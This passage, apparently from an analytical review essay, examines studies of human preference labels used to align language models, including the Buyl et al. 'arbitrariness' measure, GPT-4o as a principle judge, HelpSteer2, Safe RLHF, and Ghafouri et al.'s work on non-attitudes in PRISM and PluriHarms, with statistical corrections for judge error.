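Buyl and colleagues explain what is wrong with arbitrary choices by citing the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that the rule of law requires power to be non-arbitrary, which they take to mean predictable and fair. They see the frequency of choices against a consensus as a serious problem with alignment practice as a whole, rather than a matter of annotators' differing tastes. They compare today's process to a kangaroo court.

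The annotators who labeled these datasets never saw the 21 principles, so a label that conflicts with them doesn't show that the annotator chose arbitrarily. Anthropic had largely told its crowdworkers to use their own intuitions about harm, and the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators had other guidelines.

Summaries of the research sometimes overlook that the annotators were not given the rules their choices were compared with. *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden “Alignment Discretion” Shaping AI Behavior*, a news item from the Harvard engineering school where part of the team works, states that annotators "often override what the written rules would suggest". It would be more accurate to say that their choices often differ from what GPT-4o infers from a list of rules written for another project.

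*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) objects to the term "arbitrary discretion" from the standpoint of hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. It argues that principles always need interpreting, and that when they conflict or are indifferent, the person or model has to choose which dimension of meaning is relevant. When the principles agree, the text does constrain the answer, so the paper would call a choice against that consensus a misreading of the text, or a failure to take notice of it. This is a better description of an annotator who has a text and gets it wrong, but neither description fits the annotators here, who were never shown the list of principles. The paper also describes the measure as disagreement between annotators, when it compares one label with the principle votes.

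The measure fits the legal idea of arbitrariness poorly. Raz considers predictability part of what makes a decision non-arbitrary, and Buyl and colleagues also cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on treating similar cases alike. An annotator who rejected the principles on every consensus pair would be perfectly predictable but would score 100% on arbitrariness, while someone who flipped a coin would score 50%. The measure tracks how far decisions depart from a list of principles, whereas the legal standard is about whether they follow any stable reason. To test the legal standard, researchers would need to see whether the same annotator makes the same choice on similar pairs.

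The word "arbitrary" is easier to defend as a criticism of the developers. Labels come without reasons, no one can appeal them, and a reward model trained on them spreads their effect over millions of responses. If a company gives workers that power without stating the criteria, the process is arbitrary in a fairly ordinary sense, even if each worker has good reasons. Buyl and colleagues mostly direct their criticism at developers, and ask for datasets that record the reasons behind discretionary choices. "Departure from consensus" would be a more neutral name for the number itself.

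PKU-SafeRLHF would allow a fairer test, because its annotators had written rules. The guidelines define 19 categories of harm, and annotators must rank a response that is free of risk in all of them as safer than one that is unsafe in at least one. The share of safety labels that break this rule would measure departures from stated criteria much more directly. Buyl and colleagues mention that departures from a predefined hierarchy of principles could count as another form of arbitrariness, but they do not study it.

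### Which principles win when they conflict

In HH-RLHF, the three principles with the highest priority weights are to reject conspiracy theories, to avoid racism and sexism, and to reject cruelty. "Avoid harm" ranks fourth. "Be helpful" (19th), "be obedient" (20th) and "protect free speech" (21st) rank lowest of the 21 principles.

Some of the win rates behind this ranking are lopsided. "Avoid harm" wins 92% of its conflicts with "be helpful". "Be helpful" never wins against any of the top three principles, but it wins 80% of its conflicts with "be obedient". No principle wins every conflict with every other principle. Even "reject conspiracy theories" loses some of its conflicts with "balance both sides", though it wins 86% of them.

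In one of the published pairs, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé to get a job as a lawyer. One reply offers to help fix whatever is wrong with the résumé, and GPT-4o votes for it under "be helpful" and "be non-threatening". The other asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims, and GPT-4o votes for it under "avoid professional advice" and "prioritize common good". The annotator chose the second reply, against the "be helpful" vote. This choice probably doesn't reflect indifference to helpfulness in general, because the task was about harm and the rejected reply offered help with a deception.

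A different pair shows how a principle can win for reasons that have little to do with it. A user asks whether people are still trying to convict Donald Trump for inciting a riot. One reply says that the Justice Department is suing the president for it, and has only the vote of "be obedient". The annotator preferred a reply that calls the question too broad to answer. GPT-4o's votes for this reply include "reject conspiracy theories", so the top principle gets another win. Perhaps the annotator doubted the claim about the lawsuit, or perhaps they just thought that an evasive answer about politics was safer. (The researchers selected their examples from pairs on which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 disagreed, so they are not typical of the dataset.)

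The exact order of the ranking, such as which principle comes eighth and which eleventh, deserves little weight because HH-RLHF's test set has only about 380 conflict pairs and many of the 210 match-ups depend on few cases. The broad pattern is much more reliable, with rejection of bigotry and cruelty near the top and service to the user near the bottom.

Buyl and colleagues call the low rank of free speech a flagrant example of a fundamental right ranking below an operational guideline such as "be helpful". The rank is less alarming given the wording of the principle, which is that the AI should protect free speech and avoid censorship even when faced with potentially harmful or offensive content. Workers were asked to pick the more harmful response, so a principle that involves tolerating harmful content was almost bound to rank low. Its rank is therefore weak evidence of how much the crowdworkers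 valued freedom of expression as a legal right.

In PKU-SafeRLHF, the ranking of principles depends heavily on the question annotators were asked. "Be helpful" ranks first for both the general and helpfulness labels, but only 11th for the safety label. It ranks 19th in HH-RLHF, but the responses, prompts and annotators all differ between the two datasets, so their rankings are not directly comparable. Within PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness and safety labels come from the same pairs. The annotators evidently changed their priorities with the question, and to that extent their labels reflect the criteria they were given.

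The ranking for the general label might show whether annotators put helpfulness or safety first. Its discretion discrepancy is 25.6% with the helpfulness label and 32.1% with the safety label, so it is somewhat closer to the helpfulness ranking. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators prioritized helpfulness when giving the general label, but a gap of 6.5 points is weak evidence when the standard errors are 4.3 and 3.9 points. If anything, the arbitrariness rates suggest the opposite, since the general label's 14.4% is almost the same as the safety label's 14.0% and well below the helpfulness label's 20.0%. The two comparisons don't contradict each other, because the rankings are based on pairs where the principles conflict and the arbitrariness rates on consensus pairs. Annotators may have leaned toward helpfulness mainly when the principles conflicted.

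The PKU-SafeRLHF ranking also gives reason for caution, because "Avoid harm" is third for the helpfulness label and fourth for the safety label, but 13th for the general label. If annotators form a general judgment by weighing helpfulness and safety, a principle that ranks high on both should not fall to the middle of the list. Noise in the votes or in the fitted weights seems a more likely cause than a real preference.

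### What the conversations are about

Both datasets in the study focus on safety, which Buyl and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of open preference data. They expect that a broader analysis would strengthen their findings. Arbitrariness was twice as high in one dataset as in the other, which is a reason to doubt that either rate applies to a third.

In an earlier audit, *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) covered more data but measured something different, the human values present in HH-RLHF and two other datasets. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for work on human values and sorted the results into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned a category to each of 6,501 items from HH-RLHF, each consisting of a conversation and its final reply. On 200 items that all five coded, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. Like kappa, alpha measures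 agreement corrected for chance, and a perfect score is 1.

| Category in the hand-coded items | Share |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% |

The categories mostly describe what the user wants. A question about where to get a flu shot counts as "information seeking" because it is practical and urgent, while a question about the largest branch of the military counts as "wisdom and knowledge". "Empathy and helpfulness" means emotional support, such as for a user with anxiety, so its 6.09% share doesn't mean that only 6% of the responses are helpful in Anthropic's sense.

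Obi and colleagues used the hand-coded items to train a classifier, which they ran on all 338,704 chosen and rejected items in HH-RLHF. People who checked 500 of its classifications across the datasets judged 84% of them correct. If annotators tended to choose responses that expressed certain values, those values should be more frequent among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. The shares are in fact almost identical:

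| Category | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

Values may still have influenced the choices, even with equal totals. The two items in a pair share the whole conversation up to the final reply, so a classifier that responds to the topic will usually put them in the same category. This classifier also processes at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each item. If it keeps the beginning, as such classifiers normally do, it may miss the final reply in a long conversation. Differences within pairs can also cancel out in the totals. A category also doesn't show whether a response upholds the value or violates it, which is what a principle vote is meant to capture.

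Obi and colleagues quote an item that illustrates this last problem. A user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen reply suggests redefining "woman" and using the word "Wombo" instead. The coders filed it under civility and tolerance because that is the value at stake. Obi and colleagues cite it as one of several unethical chosen replies and argue that developers should audit such data before training on it. The example is a reason for concern about what reward models learn from, but it is weaker evidence of a bad label, because the label only ranks two replies and the rejected one may have been worse.

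The audit's results for the other two datasets don't reflect human choices. Obi and colleagues used only the first of the two answers to each question in WebGPT Comparisons, a preference dataset from OpenAI, regardless of which one people preferred. The version of Alpaca GPT-4-LLM they used has a single output for each instruction. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 78.17% of WebGPT Comparisons and 66.56% of Alpaca GPT-4-LLM, while justice and rights accounted for 0.04% and 0.17%. With so few conversations about rights, a principle such as "respect human rights" would probably have very low coverage in these datasets, and its agreement rate would be based on a small number of pairs.

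## Does the disagreement come from the annotators or from the judge model?

The disagreement probably comes from both. The 28.9% arbitrariness rate for the HH-RLHF labels comes from comparing them with GPT-4o's votes, so a wrong vote can make a sound label look arbitrary. If GPT-4o's errors are unrelated to the annotators' choices, they plausibly account for between a sixth and a little over a third of that rate. If the model and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, the true rate could be higher than 28.9%.

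### How GPT-4o produced the votes

For each principle vote, Buyl and colleagues took the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to "A" and "B" as its next token and averaged them over both orders of the responses. This format did not let GPT-4o write out any reasoning first.

The order of the responses matters because some judge models favor whichever comes first. The excluded cases, in which GPT-4o's preference changed with the order, made up only 0.7% on HH-RLHF and 3% on PKU-SafeRLHF. These low rates show that the votes are consistent, but they could still be wrong. For example, a judge that picked the longer response under every principle would never change its vote with the order.

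Buyl and colleagues justify using GPT-4o by citing its high rank on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, and earlier findings that language models match or outperform human annotators. Both rankings score models on the responses they write, so a high rank is weak evidence that GPT-4o can judge which of two responses better follows a principle. The researchers concede that even "reject cruelty" can take discretion to apply. They also warn that relying on GPT-4o may favor its perspective over the human values they want to study.

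### GPT-4o's preferences match its own votes

Buyl and colleagues also asked three language models which response was better overall, without naming a principle. The table shows how often each annotator, human or model, chose against the consensus of GPT-4o's votes.

| Annotator | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF (general label) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
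| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3 8B reward model, trained on the human labels | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% |

The three language models could answer that neither response was clearly better, and their rates exclude those pairs. Every human label marks one response as better, so part of the gap between models and people may come from hard pairs that the models left undecided. GPT-4o seems to have left many undecided. Its standard error on HH-RLHF (0.38 points) is about what 3 departures in 460 pairs would give, but the dataset has roughly 1,190 consensus pairs.

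Buyl and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's near-zero rate to its double role, since the consensus consists of its own votes. GPT-4o may apply the principles faithfully and base its overall preference on them, or it may form an overall preference first and then vote for the same response under any principle that seems relevant. In the second case, a label that "departs from the principles" would mostly be one that differs from GPT-4o's overall preference.

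Using a different judge model would help show whether the disagreement comes from the annotators or the judge. If Claude supplied the votes, its own rate might fall to nearly zero while GPT-4o's rose to around 9%, which would mean each model mainly agrees with itself. The experiment would take about 99,000 model calls on HH-RLHF (2,354 pairs, 21 principles and two orders). Clifford and colleagues estimate that 350,000 calls to their six models cost about $250, so a second judge in that price range would be affordable.

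### Whether models agree on what a principle favors

Clifford and colleagues ran a similar comparison on other data, using pairs from Chatbot Arena, AlpacaEval (a test of instruction following) and PRISM (conversations that often touch on social and ethical questions). They took 60 principles, ten proposed by each of six models, and had all six models vote under every principle. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat.

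With principles from the basic generation method, two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both judged that it applied, they favored the same response 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With refined principles, they did so 73.0% of the time, so refinement made almost no difference to whether models read the principles the same way. (The 73.0% comes from the paper's results tables. The introduction attributes it to the basic principles.)

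A single model also disagreed with itself 19.5% of the time when it voted twice under the same principle. Different models disagreed with each other on 27.8% of votes, so about 70% of that disagreement would appear even if all six interpreted the principles identically. Instability therefore seems to be the larger source of disagreement between models. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a substantial portion reflects real differences in interpretation, which may also be true.

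Agreement also varied widely between pairs of models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek agreed on 79.9% of votes, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-nano agreed on 65.4%. The wording of the principles probably matters too. Some of the generated ones are odd, such as one that favors "more specific hashtags", and GPT-4o may be more reliable on a plain statement such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things".

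### Correcting for the judge's errors

A short calculation shows how much judge errors could change the result. On consensus pairs, let a be the true share of labels that go against the principles, and let e be the share of pairs on which the judge names the wrong response. A label and a vote differ when exactly one of them is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured arbitrariness d is:

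d = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

Solving for the true rate gives:

a = (d − e) / (1 − 2e)

With a disagreement rate d of 28.9%, a judge error rate of 10% implies a true annotator error rate of 18.9/80, or 23.6%. In 1,000 consensus pairs, the annotators would be wrong on 236 and the judge on 100, including about 24 on which both would be wrong. Because they would agree on those 24, they would disagree on about 289 pairs. If the judge's error rate is 20%, the annotators' true error rate falls to 14.8%.

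No one has published GPT-4o's error rate on these 21 principles, but several results give a rough idea of it. The first is how often models agree with each other. If two judges err independently at the same rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement A equals (1 − e)² + e², which rearranges to 1 − 2e = √(2A − 1). The average agreement of 72.2% among Clifford and colleagues' six models implies an error rate of 16.7%, and the 79.9% agreement between GPT-4o and DeepSeek implies 11.3%.

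RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which one response is known to be better, gives another estimate. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, list an accuracy of 86.7% on the safety tasks for a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is an error rate of 13.3%. These tasks ask for an overall preference rather than a vote under a principle. One known flaw of the benchmark is that GPT-4 itself determined some of the reference answers, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, though their example is from a category other than safety.

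In the formula, d is at least as large as e for any annotator who is right more often than wrong. Claude differed from the consensus on 9.3% of the pairs it decided, so if the two models' errors are independent, GPT-4o was wrong on at most 9.3% of those pairs.

| Basis for the estimate | Judge error rate | Corrected arbitrariness, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from Claude's preferences | 9.3% | 24.1% |
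| Agreement between GPT-4o and DeepSeek | 11.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o on RewardBench's safety tasks | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| Average agreement among six models | 16.7% | 18.3% |

The last estimate is probably too pessimistic because it treats a consensus as no more reliable than a single vote. When several principles favor the same response, all of those votes must be wrong for the consensus to be wrong. If only some are wrong, the votes conflict and the pair is not counted. This does not help when the consensus consists of one vote, which is probably common in both datasets.

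A judge can also vote under a principle that is irrelevant to the pair. Neither answer is then right, so the label will differ from the vote about half the time, and each such vote has half the effect of a wrong one. If this happened on 20% of consensus pairs, the corrected rate would be 23.6%, the same as for a 10% error rate.

In PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety labels differ from the consensus on only 14.0% of pairs, so the judge's error rate can't exceed 14% if its errors are independent. If it were 10%, the corrected disagreement rates would be 5.5% for the general label, 12.5% for helpfulness and 5.0% for safety. Independent errors can shrink a real difference between two sets of labels but can't create one, so the correction widens the gap between the helpfulness and safety labels from 6 points to 7.5.

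The reward model in the earlier table gives a separate reason to think that the annotators contribute to the disagreement. It differed from GPT-4o's votes on only 21.8% of consensus pairs, compared with 28.9% for the human labels, even though it learned from human labels and never saw the votes. If the labels were right on every pair and GPT-4o made all the mistakes, a reward model that copied the labels imperfectly would add its own errors and should differ from the votes at least as often as the labels do. The most likely explanation for the lower rate is that training on many labels averages out individual mistakes, but the Llama model underneath may also have already had preferences similar to GPT-4o's.

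### When judge and annotator make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption, because some pairs are hard for everyone. Without it, the result also depends on c, the share of pairs on which the judge and the annotator are both wrong:

d = a + e − 2c

If the annotator and the judge are never wrong on the same pair, c is 0 and the true rate is d − e. If the annotator is also wrong wherever the judge is, c equals e and the true rate is d + e. With a judge error rate of only 10%, the true rate on HH-RLHF could therefore be anywhere from 18.9% to 38.9%, and the corrected figure of 23.6% is one value in that range.

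A bias shared by the annotators and the judge model makes labels appear to follow the principles more closely than they do. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that did not work. GPT-4o saw only the text and could not open links, so it may have been fooled too. If both chose the response with an invented link, the measure would count the label as following the principles, even though one of the 21 principles tells the AI to give only information it is very confident is valid.

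Labels look less accurate than they are when the judge model and the annotator have opposite biases. If the judge overrates detailed answers and the annotator overrates refusals, they will always disagree when a detailed answer competes with a refusal, and one of them will always be right. Every judge error on these pairs is then counted as an annotator error, so the disagreement rate overstates how often the annotator is wrong.

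Shared bias is the greater worry for PKU-SafeRLHF because GPT-4 influenced the labels. Using a judge from another company would remove errors specific to OpenAI's models, but not errors that most language models share with each other or with people.

### Human ratings of each criterion

Researchers can avoid the judge model by having people rate each criterion. The largest dataset here built this way is HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA released in 2024. Wang and colleagues had about 1,000 annotators in the United States rate 21,362 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response. The ratings don't include harmlessness.

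The table shows how well annotators agreed on each criterion and how closely ratings on that criterion correlated with helpfulness ratings. Agreement is a weighted Cohen's kappa that penalizes disagreements by the square of the difference between ratings, so a 0 against a 4 counts 16 times as much as a 0 against a 1. The last column uses the formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π to convert the correlation r into a rough estimate of how often the response rated higher on a criterion would also be rated higher on helpfulness.

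| Criterion | Kappa, first round | Kappa, final data | Correlation with helpfulness | Rough agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 89% |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 52% |

The percentages are only approximate, because the conversion assumes bell-shaped ratings and the same correlation within pairs as across the whole dataset. But the difference between correctness and the other criteria is large. HelpSteer2's annotators seem to have taken "helpful" to mean "correct" more than anything else. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more once nearly all responses are coherent. In the older HelpSteer dataset, which used weaker models, helpfulness correlated less with correctness (0.85) and more with coherence (0.63)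 than in HelpSteer2.

The 0.94 may still overstate how much annotators relied on correctness. It is higher than the agreement between two people rating the same criterion, which reached only 0.79. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that some annotators formed one overall impression and entered it under both headings, which psychologists call a halo effect. This resembles the suspicion about GPT-4o, that its overall preference drives its votes on individual principles.

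Coherence has a different problem, in that most responses scored near the top, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4. Kappa is low when one answer dominates, and the narrow range also limits how well coherence ratings can predict anything else.

Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for two reasons, and the published data don't show how much each contributed. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, for instance on how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. They and their vendor also discarded about half of all annotations, including those from people who often disagreed with others. When five people had rated a response, only the three most similar ratings stayed in the data.

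Keeping only the ratings that agree most can produce agreement even when raters choose at random. If five people choose between two responses by coin flip, at least three will always agree, and keeping only those three gives perfect agreement. The effect in HelpSteer2 is much smaller because the scale is finer and most responses had only three raters. Still, the final kappa covers only the ratings that were kept, so the first-round figure is a better guide to how much people agree before filtering.

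NVIDIA's next dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, can't be used to test which criteria predict the overall choice, because its annotators didn't rate criteria separately. Wang and colleagues asked more than 6,400 people to say which of two responses was better and by how much, and to justify their choice in one or two sentences. The 40,476 pairs include science, programming and 13 languages other than English, and annotators for those subjects needed a relevant degree, work experience or fluency. Weighted kappa was 0.89, but the team again calculated it after keeping only the three most similar answers and removing pairs with large disagreements.

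The team prohibited using language models for annotation. They write that they know of no evidence on how well the preferences of a model told to play a specialist match those of real specialists. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hired specialists for annotation in 2025, but that shows only that the companies found the work worth paying for. Buyl and colleagues cite earlier studies in support of model annotators, including one that compares ChatGPT with crowdworkers, but matching crowdworkers is a lower standard than matching an expert who applies a written rule.

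PKU-SafeRLHF could provide a direct test of how two stated criteria, helpfulness and safety, combine into one choice. Some of its pairs have a helpfulness label, a safety label and a general preference label, so anyone with the data could count how often the general label agrees with each of the other two. Ji and colleagues don't include that count in their main results. The arbitrariness rates of 20% for helpfulness and 14% for safety imply that those two labels differ from each other on between 6% and 34% of consensus pairs. These limits hold even if GPT-4o's votes are wrong.

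The earlier *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports how often crowdworkers agreed with each other when they judged helpfulness and safety separately and when they gave a single combined label. These figures include no votes from judge models. The last column uses the same formula as for two judge models. It assumes, for simplicity, that each pair has a right answer and that each worker gets it wrong independently at the same rate.

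| Question | Agreement between crowdworkers | Implied error rate per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 69.0% | 19% |
| Safety only | 66.5% | 21% |
| One combined label | 61.7% | 26% |

Naming a single criterion raised agreement by 5 to 7 points. In quality checks on a tenth of the data, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels for helpfulness and safety, but less than 80% of the combined labels. Some of the disagreement over a combined label therefore seems to come from how people weigh helpfulness against safety.

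Most of the disagreement remained when workers had only one criterion to consider. The implied error rates of 19% and 21% are close to the corrected arbitrariness of 18% to 24% for HH-RLHF, so ordinary human inconsistency could plausibly produce a rate of that size. The comparison is loose, because the prompts and responses differ and *Safe RLHF* counts all pairs, including those where principles would conflict. The workers' true error rates could also be higher if they made the same mistakes as each other.

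## How many labels are given without a clear criterion?

The available evidence doesn't give a reliable count. GPT-4o found no listed principle that favored either response on a third of the HH-RLHF pairs and almost half of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, but the annotators may still have had good reasons for their choices. Asking the same person twice is a better test. In two datasets of ratings, people who rated the same or nearly the same content twice changed their score by at least 15 points out of 100 in roughly 20% to 30% of cases. Some of them probably had no opinion, but others may have read the wording differently or left a slider untouched.

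### Four situations that produce the same label

Suppose a user asks for a birthday message to a colleague, and both replies are polite and harmless. The annotator has to choose one and clicks on the first. Any of these situations could lie behind the label:

- No listed principle applies. The researchers' list is mostly about harm and rights, which don't separate two birthday messages.
- The two responses are equally good.
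- The annotator has a reason that isn't on the list, such as disliking jokes about age.
- The annotator has no preference but must choose.

An indifference share shows only that no listed principle applies, which is compatible with all three of the other situations. Since the calculation leaves out the human labels, it can't show how annotators chose. Buyl and colleagues raise only the possibility that choices on these pairs are irrational, idiosyncratic or meaningless.

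The share isn't an upper limit on careless labels either, since people can also click at random on consensus pairs.

Researchers need extra data to distinguish the other three situations:

| Situation | If the form allows a tie | If the same pair comes up again | If the form asks for a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good responses | Annotator marks a tie | About half of forced choices change | Annotator reports little difference |
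| Unlisted reason | Annotator still picks one | The choice stays the same | Annotator names the reason |
| No preference | Annotator may mark a tie | About half of forced choices change | Annotator may make one up |

Labels from one annotator don't show whether two responses are equal or the annotator has no preference between them. Labels from other annotators can help, because if nearly all of them choose the same response, the two are probably not equal.

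Repeated choices can also be used to estimate how many labels were given without a preference. If people without a preference pick at random, they reverse their earlier choice half the time, while people with a stable reason never do. A reversal rate of 10% would then mean that 20% of the labels were random picks. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in the more widely used datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice, so this calculation isn't possible for most of the data that developers train on.

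### What survey researchers found

Survey researchers found the same problem decades earlier. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion. Researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a non-attitude. According to the summary by Ghafouri and colleagues, people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option can dramatically change a survey's results.

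The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme case in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). People often have no preference until they are asked, and then build one from whatever considerations seem relevant. A constructed preference reflects something the person cares about, but it can change with the wording or the method of asking. In an experiment that Slovic published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Ratings and choices can therefore disagree even when the same person gives both, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about preference labels from ratings.

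Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI researchers have spent years studying how to combine labels but have made almost no effort to check whether the labels are preferences at all. They divide annotators' responses into four types. Non-attitudes carry no information about values, constructed preferences carry some, and genuine preferences carry the most, though some genuine preferences are more settled than others. The fourth type, measurement artifacts, comes from a failure of the task, such as a participant misreading it.

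Comparing two concrete responses is often easier than answering an abstract political question, so they don't claim that all annotation resembles Converse's surveys. They are more worried about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

Repeated questions can't detect different readings of a word such as "helpful", because each annotator may stick to one reading.

### When the same person rates similar content twice

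Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets. One was PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Each participant typed an opening message, saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and produced two replies at each turn, which the participant also rated.

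The other dataset contains prompts but no model responses. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline prompts because they wanted to study disagreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched both datasets for cases of one person rating very similar content more than once. They counted a gap of 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the shifts, as inconsistent. The last row of the table comes from their more detailed breakdown, which includes only gaps of more than 15 points.

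| Pairs rated by the same person | Number | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, near-duplicates | 683 | 136 (19.9%) |
| PluriHarms, similar prompts | 673 | 240 (35.7%) |
| PluriHarms, only prompts that make the same request | 281 | 82 (29.2%) |

If people placed the slider at random both times, about 72% of pairs would differ by 15 points or more. All three rates are far below that, so most of these ratings aren't random.

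The 35.7% for PluriHarms overstates the problem, so the 29.2% is the better figure. The 35.7% covers seven pairs of prompts, but by the researchers' analysis only three of them make the same request in different words. In each of the other four, one prompt deserves a higher harm rating. For example, one prompt asks how a middle school records its students' grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about them. People who rated the second prompt more than 15 points higher did what the researchers thought correct, but were still counted as inconsistent. Across the four pairs, such cases make up 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies (44%).

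The three equivalent pairs also differ from each other. In one pair, both prompts ask how to push a nuclear reactor beyond its safety limits by manipulating its boron levels, and one annotator rated them 100 and 0. The average ratings were 79.6 for the prompt that mentions ignoring alarms and 64.7 for the one that asks how to maximize power output. A gap that large suggests that many people saw a real difference between the requests, and maximizing power sounds more like ordinary engineering.

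Two prompts about reverse-engineering an app to find security weaknesses had almost identical average ratings (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22.2% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Only 5% did so for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, where the right answer was obvious.

The PRISM figure has a similar weakness. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the rest, the responses were similar but not identical, so some of the gaps may reflect a real difference in quality.

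Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure is hard to reconcile with 19.9% but close to the 55% they found in a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. If they matched that pool on prompts alone, it would include different models' replies to the same prompt, and an annotator who rated those replies differently would just be expressing an opinion about which is better.

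A follow-up survey of 15 people adds little. Two of them (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart to prompts that differed only in wording. But the average ratings of the two wordings differed by 17.7 points, which is very unlikely if only two people's scores differed by 15 points or more.

### The 44 ratings of identical content

The strictest test in PRISM uses 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and assigned it to one of their four types.

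| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that a good person can't lead an insurrection | 63, 85 |

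The researchers suggest that the annotator saw the answer to the Kanye West question as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. They could not think of any preference that would explain why scores for the greeting ranged across the whole scale.

The 57% applies only to these 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the scores were far apart. It isn't the share of all ratings, or even of repeated ratings, that are non-attitudes. The 25 cases make up less than 4% of the 683 near-duplicate pairs, but that isn't a good estimate either, since someone with no opinion can give similar scores twice by luck or habit. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings.

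The classification also depends heavily on how Ghafouri and colleagues judged the content. They called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't imagine anyone having a real preference about it, and they put all 18 cases of small talk and 7 of the 8 factual questions in that category. Because they used the content to assign the categories, a strong link between content and category was close to guaranteed, yet they present that link as evidence that the categories are meaningful. They do describe the classifications as interpretations and admit that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

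These cases also give little support to the paper's larger argument that people often give unstable answers on the value judgments that matter most for AI. All the non-attitudes came from small talk and factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes.

Some of the ratings may have been given on the same occasion. In one non-attitude case, a participant scored two copies of the same response 100 and 50. In that response, the model answers a thank-you by saying that it was happy to give tips on investing money. A sentence that specific is unlikely to appear in two conversations. It seems more likely that the model produced it twice on one screen, since PRISM showed two samples from the same model after the opening turn.

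Four of the nine published PRISM examples, including the greeting, contain a score of exactly 50, although participants couldn't see the numbers. If the slider started in the middle, some of these scores may come from people who never moved it rather than from people who had no opinion.

Context may explain other gaps, because participants rated opening replies next to those of other models. The same greeting could get a higher rating beside a broken reply than beside a better one. Kirk and colleagues also warn that the slider is more demanding than a simple choice and adds noise to each person's ratings.

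Ratings can also change without changing which response a person prefers. Someone might score two responses 80 and 60 one day and 55 and 35 the next. Both scores fell by 25 points, but the preference label would be the same on both days. A person who rates both responses 70 has no preference, but a forced choice would still record one.

### What happens when researchers remove inconsistent annotators

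Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent PluriHarms annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This is their strongest evidence that annotator inconsistency has practical consequences.

They did not use repeated ratings here. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers looked at how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme:

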